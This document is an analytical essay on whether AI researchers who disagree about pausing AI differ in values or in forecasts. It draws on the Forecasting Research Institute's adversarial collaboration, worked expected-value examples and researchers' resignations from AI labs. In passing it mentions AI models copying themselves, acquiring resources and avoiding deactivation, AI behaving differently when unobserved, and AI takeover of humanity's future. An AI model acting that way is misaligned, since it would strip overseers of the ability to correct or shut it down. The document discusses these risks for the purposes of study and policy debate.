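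Karnofsky has said he would pause immediately if the whole world would, and Christiano's position in 2023 was nearly the same. They share a fairly strong precautionary principle, and neither ruled out a pause by only some countries. Karnofsky thought a well-supported American moratorium would probably be good, while Christiano considered the effects of a Western pause ambiguous. They were unsure whether such a pause would reduce the risk, which doesn't count against a shared precautionary attitude.

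Belrose is a harder case. International cooperation would not change her mind, and she puts the burden of proof on the people who want restrictions. But she takes permanent tyranny as seriously as other researchers take extinction, and she accepts some regulation of dangerous models. These views amount to a weak form of precaution, much weaker than Elmore's. She also scrutinized the ways a pause could fail much more than the ways continuing could, whereas a cautious person would normally be equally suspicious of both.

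Narayanan and Kapoor would spend money now to reduce uncertain harms, which is a kind of precaution even though they reject the term. Their essay gives less reason to think they would make a special sacrifice to avoid an irreversible outcome. Ng and LeCun would still doubt the danger even if their objection about governments were removed. To show whether they share a precautionary attitude, they would have to say what they would give up if they came to believe the danger was real.

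## Whether the disagreement is about values or about facts

Researchers who are equally unwilling to risk a permanent loss can still disagree about a pause because their forecasts differ. If most disagreement about AI is like this, researchers with opposite policies could share a precautionary attitude, and evidence might eventually bring them together. If they instead differ in how much they would give up to avoid the same danger, evidence alone won't be enough to resolve the disagreement. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), observed that people in policy debates rely on forecasts even when they don't state them.

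### The same values, three results

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the forecasts. Suppose a future without a catastrophe is worth 100 units and a future with one is worth nothing. A one-year pause costs 0.5 units in delayed benefits, whatever happens later, and cuts the probability of catastrophe, *p*, by a tenth. The expected values are:

- Continue: 100 × (1 − *p*)
- Pause: 100 × (1 − 0.9*p*) − 0.5

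Pausing is therefore worth 10*p* − 0.5 more than continuing, so it pays only if *p* is above 5%.

| Probability of catastrophe without a pause | Probability with a pause | Value of continuing | Value of pausing | Gain from pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% (a tenth lower) | 80 | 81.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.09% (a tenth lower) | 99.9 | 99.41 | −0.49 |
| 20% | 21% (a twentieth higher) | 80 | 78.5 | −1.5 |

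The values are the same in every row. At a 0.1% risk, even a pause that removed all the danger would not be worthwhile, because it would gain 0.1 units and lose 0.5. The person in the last row is as worried as the person in the first but, like Nora Belrose, expects a pause to backfire.

A cautious person might object to using averages when extinction is possible. Maximin avoids averages by comparing only the worst outcomes, but it doesn't favour pausing here. The worst outcome of continuing is a catastrophe, worth 0. The worst outcome of pausing is a catastrophe plus the loss from the delay, worth −0.5, so maximin favours continuing. If the delay doesn't matter once everyone is dead, the options tie. In both cases maximin leaves out the fall in risk from 20% to 18%, which was the purpose of the pause.

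Another rule is to choose whatever makes a catastrophe least likely. This favours the pause in the first two rows and continuing in the third, so it still requires a forecast of what the pause would do. But in the second row, someone who follows this rule and someone who uses averages would disagree about the pause even if they agreed on every fact. Their different attitudes to risk lead to different decisions only because the probability is low.

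*Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* also discusses a well-known weakness of the rule, called "Pascal's mugging". Anyone can invent a disaster with a tiny probability and enormous stakes, and a person who acts on every such story can't make sensible decisions. The paper's remedy includes establishing a minimum probability for the disaster and looking for other dangers that deserve as much attention.

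### The adversarial collaboration

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports FRI's attempt to find out why thoughtful people give such different probabilities. FRI used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The 11 sceptics had put the risk of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in an FRI tournament in 2022, and had given good reasons for their forecasts. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts, and two were experts in relevant fields. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, whom the organizers expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Staff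 at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

Because of this selection, the size of the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided AI researchers are. Most of the sceptics were not AI researchers. The study is more useful for finding out why such a disagreement persists.

The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with a member of the other group, in which they summarized each other's views. They also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates of the risk. The organizers and participants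 came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the organizers collected quick forecasts on 33 questions and detailed ones on four.

#### Estimates before and after

The main forecast was the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that left the world with a tiny economy or fewer than a million people for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than "irreversible outcome" in the earlier sections because it excludes a future in which people survive but permanently lose control to AI.

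| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The concerned participants' median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 167 times at the end. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, which the definition of catastrophe did not include.

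When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the best arguments on each side, the two groups gave similar lists, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. It is also not unusual for adversarial collaborations like this one to change few minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, only about 34% reported that anyone's beliefs had shifted, while 24% reported no shift and 41% called it complicated.

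#### The questions that best explained the gap

The crux that would bring the groups closest together was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar organization would conclude by 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

Two participants' forecasts show why even this question would narrow the gap so little. A concerned participant, given the alias Yael, put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9%, and Blake, a sceptic, put it at 0.20%. If testers found the abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, so they would disagree more. If testers didn't find them, Yael would fall to 19.4% and Blake's estimate would barely change. Both thought the second result more likely, so on average the answer would narrow their disagreement by about one percentage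 point out of 22.7. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 makes a reassuring answer seem less likely, but it doesn't settle the question, because a yes requires testers to find all three abilities.

Each group would learn most if people it already trusted changed their minds. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. The most informative question for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano, would halve their estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic would not move.

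Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about an enforced international pause of at least six months. The concerned group's median estimate was 9% if such a pause happened by 2030 and about 22% if it didn't. The sceptics' figures were 0.09% and 0.10%. Of the nine sceptics who answered, five thought a pause would not change their estimate, two would become less worried and two more worried. A world whose governments could agree on a pause would probably be safer in other ways too, so these figures don't measure the effect of the pause itself. But they suggest that the groups would disagree about a pause even if both judged it only by its expected results.

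#### Longer horizons

The groups agreed much more when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. Both thought that by 2100 AI would probably be better than people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work (88% for the concerned group, 90% for the sceptics). They also estimated the likelihood of a set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being.

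| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. Over the whole period, the concerned group put the chance of a bad outcome at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

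Most of the agreement between the two groups comes from counting a wider range of harms, so it does not show that they fear the same thing and disagree only about when it will happen. For the period before 2100, the wider range reduces the ratio between their estimates from about 167 to less than 5, and the longer period then reduces it to 1.3. Some of the added harms, such as a fall in well-being, could be temporary, so the sceptics' 30% is not their estimate of an irreversible outcome.

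### What the study found about values

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants what would happen but not how much they cared about it, so the study did not measure moral values. They traced the disagreement partly to different expectations about how soon AI would surpass people, what goals it would develop, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. They also found deeper differences in worldview. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while concerned participants reasoned from what happened to other species after a more intelligent one arrived.

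Some of the sceptics' comments suggest that they were cautious. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should get the same policy response as a 25% chance. When asked for the concerned side's best arguments, sceptics were much more likely than concerned participants to mention caution about unlikely but extreme dangers. This makes sense, since somebody who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% doesn't need a special principle for unlikely events. But the comments come from a few people, and most sceptics put the risk of existential catastrophe well below 1%.

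Later work mostly supports the view that forecasts matter more than values. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, examines the limits of the method. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses what prominent optimists and pessimists argued on Lex Fridman's podcast about extinction, jobs and human relationships, and describes their disagreements as "primarily causal and predictive rather than moral". The clusters of belief that Field found among AI experts also fit this view.

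However, podcast arguments are weak evidence about motives. Guests want to persuade a large audience, and "a pause would backfire" is more persuasive than "I care less about this than you do". A difference in values could be important and still rarely come up.

If the disagreement is mainly about forecasts, it would help to know who forecasts better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared 38 short-term forecasts from the 2022 tournament with what had happened by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute hopes to learn more from questions that resolve in 2030, including whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risks.

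### How attitudes can affect probabilities

The "same values, different facts" reading assumes that people estimate probabilities first and then apply their values. That assumption is doubtful when so little evidence constrains the estimates.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, illustrates the problem with a die. You know that one side has a star, but as many as four might. If somebody asks how confident you are of rolling a star, 1/6 is a reasonable answer, because you are sure of only one side. If they ask whether a star could come up, you might answer 4/6. Similarly, a cautious researcher may report something close to the highest risk that the evidence allows, while a colleague reports only the risk that the evidence has established. They would seem to disagree about a fact, but the difference would come from how they treat ignorance.

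A theorem by Robert Aumann also suggests that differences in evidence don't fully explain the disagreement. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that rational people who start with the same beliefs must reach the same probability once their estimates and their rationality are common knowledge. The FRI participants discussed their estimates for weeks and remained far apart. Real people don't fully meet the theorem's conditions, but the most likely explanation is that the two groups started with different beliefs about how the world works. Those beliefs aren't moral values, but they may be just as hard to change through debate.

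Low estimates can also depend on other people's caution. One FRI sceptic, under the alias James, said his forecast was low partly because safety researchers' high forecasts made a serious response more likely. This is reasonable as a forecast, but using the resulting low probability to argue against precautions would be circular. The *p* in the worked example has to be the probability if nobody pauses, and a forecaster who already expects governments to restrain AI has estimated a different probability.

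### The burden of proof

People also differ in what they assume until proven wrong. One concerned participant in the FRI project called the sceptics' reasoning "default-success" and the concerned group's "default-failure". Sceptics listed everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed everything that would have to go right for it to survive.

Whether a person lists the steps needed for extinction or the steps needed for survival can by itself produce a gap like the one between the two groups. Suppose, with invented figures, that extinction requires four steps and each has a 20% chance. The risk is then 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If survival instead requires three steps and each has a 90% chance, the chance of survival is 0.9³, or about 73%, which leaves a risk of about 27%. None of these probabilities sounds unreasonable by itself. The two lists can't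 both be complete, but a person who starts with one may never write the other.

In one call, Blake and a concerned participant, Wesley, agreed about much of the evidence but disagreed about what to expect where evidence was lacking. Blake said that existing safeguards didn't seem sufficient and that he didn't know whether people would invent better ones in time. Wesley couldn't understand how Blake could believe this and still put the risk at about one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was allowing for countless possibilities nobody had thought of. Wesley wanted to know why people would turn out fine in nearly all of them.

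The burden of proof also depends on whether the claim is that a danger deserves attention or that AI should be restricted. *Big bang, low bar* criticizes an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed worries about extinction from AI as fearmongering. It argues that the bar for taking such a danger seriously should be low, without taking a side on whether the danger is real. A person could accept this and still put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, as Belrose does, rather than on developers, as Holly Elmore does. This disagreement is about values as well as facts, since it concerns who should bear the consequences while the danger is uncertain.

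### Delayed benefits and future generations

In the worked example, a year's delay loses 0.5 units of value and the future is worth 100. Both figures are value judgements. Somebody who cares mainly about people alive today might put the loss at 3 units, because many of them could die waiting for new treatments. The pause would then be worthwhile only if *p* were above 30%, so this person would reject it at 20%. Somebody who gives equal weight to thousands of future generations might consider one year almost negligible and put the loss at 0.005 units. The threshold would then fall to 0.05%, so even a sceptic with these values who put *p* at 0.1% would support the pause.

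There are signs that AI researchers differ in their values. Andrew Ng counted lost innovations against the pause proposed in 2023, whereas David Krueger puts preventing extinction first. However, they also disagree about how realistic extinction is. AE Studio's survey found a link between valuing liberty and views on a pause or slowdown, which is more direct evidence that values matter.

The AI Impacts question about pace removed one factual disagreement, whether rivals would slow down too, but respondents could still disagree about how large the danger is and whether extra time would reduce it. To isolate values, a survey would have to specify those facts too, for example a 5% risk that a year's pause would cut to 4%, and then ask how long a delay in AI's benefits each researcher would accept in return.

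## What researchers have done when caution had a cost

Some AI risk researchers have given something up for safety, by risking money, leaving the industry or criticizing the company that employs them. These actions are stronger evidence of a precautionary attitude than a signature or a survey answer about what someone would give up. But few researchers have taken them, and the same attitude can lead one researcher to resign and another to stay.

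### What leaving cost

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later started the AI Futures Project, resigned from OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company because he wanted to speak openly about safety, according to 80,000 Hours. The refusal put about $2 million of his shares at risk, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. He made the decision when he could still have lost the shares, so whether he eventually kept them matters little here.

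Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its general abilities, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In a post on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said he was leaving the industry, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

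Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he spent only four of those months at Anthropic and left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still holds shares in OpenAI, so he could profit from the industry he criticized. His largest sacrifice was probably the pay he would have earned by staying in AI. Axios also pointed out that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and presumably owned their shares by then, so leaving would have cost them less.

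These sacrifices partly answer the charge that warnings about extinction are marketing. That charge returned when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that some people called Hubinger's post a calculated use of fear, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The suspicion is reasonable for somebody who may own Anthropic shares, but it doesn't fit Coxon, who gave up his chance to own any.

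Researchers who resign can also gain attention. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, while a nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million (Fortune, 2026). Researchers who resign now know they might reach a very large audience. Those who left earlier had less reason to expect that, so their resignations are slightly better evidence of conviction.

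### Why they left

Coxon's argument was precautionary, since he was acting on a danger he foresaw. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. According to the Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade*, he also argued that anyone who wants to rush AI alignment should first be far more certain that no safer path exists. Like the Wingspread text, this puts the burden of proof on developers. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, which would be a slowdown at the fourth level of commitment or higher.

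Other researchers left for different reasons. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Alex Turner, whom McLean had interviewed, left Google DeepMind after it signed a Pentagon deal that, according to *The People Who Know AI Best Are Quitting* (Noetel, 2026), permitted "killer drones". His departure shows that he would act on a principle, but people can object to weapons for reasons other than precaution.

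Mrinank Sharma's reasons are less clear. He left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he thanked his colleagues, wrote that much at the company had inspired him, and announced a period of silence.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026 after overseeing the safety reports on 12 major launches. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz describes him as not very worried about existential risk. Robinson wants laboratories to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one human error can't cause a disaster. He also believes that nobody yet knows how to align AI, and that before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, researchers need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when unobserved.

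That last demand comes close to the fifth level, prohibition until safety is shown. Robinson reached it through ordinary safety engineering, while Coxon started from the fear that AI could kill everyone. They would probably agree that companies should not build much more powerful systems yet. This looks like an incompletely theorized agreement, and it is more convincing than most because both men gave up jobs. It might not last, since Robinson could accept safety methods that Coxon would consider inadequate for superintelligence.

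### Why others stayed

Hubinger's reply to Coxon shows that two researchers can act differently even when they disagree little about the danger. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic although he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed the company was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

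Their jobs may explain part of why Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. Coxon's work made models more capable, so by leaving he stopped contributing to what he feared. If Hubinger left, Anthropic would lose someone who works to make its models safe. Both could be following the same rule, to do whatever makes a catastrophe less likely. Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in the same month that he warned of an irreversible loss of control.

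In a series of filmed interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Asked why he stayed, he said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk, the Czech technology site Smartmania reports. Outsiders can't easily check that belief, and a well-paid researcher has an incentive to hold it. In his favour, Nanda has criticized the industry while working in it. AIWI lists him among the signatories of Right to Warn, a 2024 campaign for AI company employees who want to speak publicly about risks.

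Some people stay for reasons unrelated to caution. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews people in Silicon Valley off the record, described a man who thought superintelligent AIs would deserve the future more than humans do. According to Qureshi's summary of the podcast, Sun does not think this belief is common in the laboratories. Money, ambition and interest in the work are presumably far more common motives. A researcher can have several of these motives and still sincerely want to reduce the risk.

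Leaving a company reveals more about a researcher's attitude than staying does, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 500 of whom have a precautionary attitude. In one year, 20 of the cautious researchers resign in protest, and so do 5 of the others, perhaps over a military contract. Of the 25 who resign, 80% are cautious. Of the 975 who stay, 480 are cautious, or about 49%, nearly the same share as before. Resigning is fairly good evidence that a researcher is cautious, but staying is almost no evidence either way. The number of resignations also doesn't show how many cautious people the company employs.

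### Who agreed to be filmed

Palisade recorded 22 interviews with current and former laboratory staff for its website frominside.ai, and had published 12 when the press reported on the project in September 2026. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said laboratories were racing "kind of blindfolded" when they should be taking very careful steps, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Participants also said that laboratories celebrated employees who built new models more than those who urged caution. If so, criticism can hurt an employee's career even without punishment.

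Palisade acknowledges that the interviews don't represent laboratory staff as a whole. It approached people through its own contacts, and those who agreed to be interviewed mostly had something to say. Members of safety teams are over-represented, and Ladish is the only participant in the first 12 interviews who had worked at Anthropic. Palisade also broadly agrees with Coxon, which may have made it easier to recruit people who shared his view.

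Not all of the participants' estimates are unusual, however. Nanda's 10% equals the median answer in the 2024 AI Impacts survey, although that question also covered permanent disempowerment. Unlike most survey respondents, he gave his answer on camera, under his own name, while working for a laboratory. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers they should definitely distrust what she said, because the laboratory pays her. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* considered this the most honest reply to the suspicion of marketing. It also found that the interviews described the danger well but offered no shared solution.

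Testimony of this kind can spread quickly without anyone changing their mind. Mowshowitz calls the statements that followed Coxon's resignation a "preference cascade", in which people who had hidden an opinion reveal it once they see others doing so. Each new speaker takes a smaller risk than the one before, so the number of worried researchers who speak up in such a period may reflect how safe it has become to speak more than how cautious researchers are.

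### A pledge to stop work together

Many researchers may keep working because they think one resignation would change nothing. In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed that researchers promise to stop work on making AI more capable for at least K months, if at least N employees at each leading laboratory made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work but do only safety research. The idea came partly from biologists who had voluntarily halted their work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

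A website would publish the number of pledges at each laboratory without identifying the laboratory. Names would stay confidential until the condition was met. The author could not lead the project and offered it to anyone willing to take it on. The first step would be a survey asking laboratory staff which version, if any, they would accept.

This would be a conditional pause at the third level of commitment, but it would be triggered by other people's willingness to stop rather than by a sign of danger. Unlike the open letters, it would therefore test whether researchers who say "I would stop if everyone else did" will commit to doing so. Making that promise would require almost no sacrifice unless enough colleagues joined.

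The condition is very hard to meet, because the laboratory with the fewest pledges determines the result. In the proposal's example, three laboratories have 27, 98 and 125 pledges. If N were 50, the laboratory with 27 would keep the pledges from taking effect, even though 250 people had promised to stop. The full list has seven companies, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. By comparison, "Pacing the Frontier" had at most 18 signatories from outside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta on the day it appeared, though it was a letter to the US government and so hardly aimed at Chinese staff.

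A commenter estimated that less trustworthy laboratories were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need help from people at xAI. The commenter also warned that progress may come to depend more on computing power than on researchers, and a walkout would then slow it very little. The author replied that laboratories still needed their researchers, but agreed that the opportunity might be disappearing.

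Refusing the pledge would not show a lack of caution, because participants could lose their jobs, and foreign researchers on some US work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. The author thought low participation would still strengthen the case for regulation by showing that researchers were reluctant to act on their own. That seems right, but fear of losing their family's right to stay in the country could explain this reluctance as easily as indifference to the risk could.

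### Whether one laboratory could stop

Irving told Reuters that companies were "overplaying the extent to which this is a pure coordination problem" and could stop unilaterally. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had promised that month to pace development, but Irving was unimpressed and took their promises to mean only "don't speed up a lot".

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, described a plan in which one laboratory would stop its capabilities research, on terms that suit how it is organized, and move the staff to alignment and product work. It would resume training if other laboratories did not follow. The laboratory would lose at most roughly the progress it would have made during the pause, and it would learn whether rivals are willing to stop. Waiting has option value when it yields this kind of information.

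The alternative is for a company to promise to pause if others do. Irving argues that such a promise isn't necessarily easier to obtain, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies rarely do. His own plan has a similar problem, since the laboratory would have to judge whether its pause was working. But it would already have paused by then, so uncertainty would prolong the pause instead of preventing it.

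#### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

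Under the old pledge, inadequate safeguards alone were enough to require a pause. The new condition matters most in a close race, when Coxon would expect the most pressure to cut corners. It's also vague, because people can disagree about how large a lead counts as significant. In 2023 the worry was that a company might ignore or reinterpret its own threshold. Anthropic instead changed its commitment openly, which is more honest but leaves outsiders with less to rely on.

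The change rests on the familiar argument that a company that stops alone only helps its rivals. Coxon described Anthropic's reasoning similarly, as a belief that somebody less careful will get there if Anthropic does not, and called it a "hubristic gamble". Irving's plan also counts against the argument, because a limited pause need not mean giving up the race. But Nora Belrose and Christiano had both doubted that a pause by only some developers would reduce the risk, so a cautious company could drop a unilateral pledge in good faith.

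If coordination is the real obstacle, though, such a company should want governments to be able to stop everyone. Anthropic's conduct here is open to criticism. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* analyses a draft federal bill that he says the company had been quietly circulating. Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could halt the training of a model only by persuading a court that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would expire after 45 days, and states would lose the power to halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

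These terms put the burden of proof on the government, the reverse of what Coxon wanted. Wiblin could not tell whether even a credible 10% chance of extinction in the following year would be enough for an order. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% over a decade could mean as little as about 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly. A danger that one of Anthropic's senior researchers takes very seriously might therefore not be imminent enough for the government to act under the company's bill.
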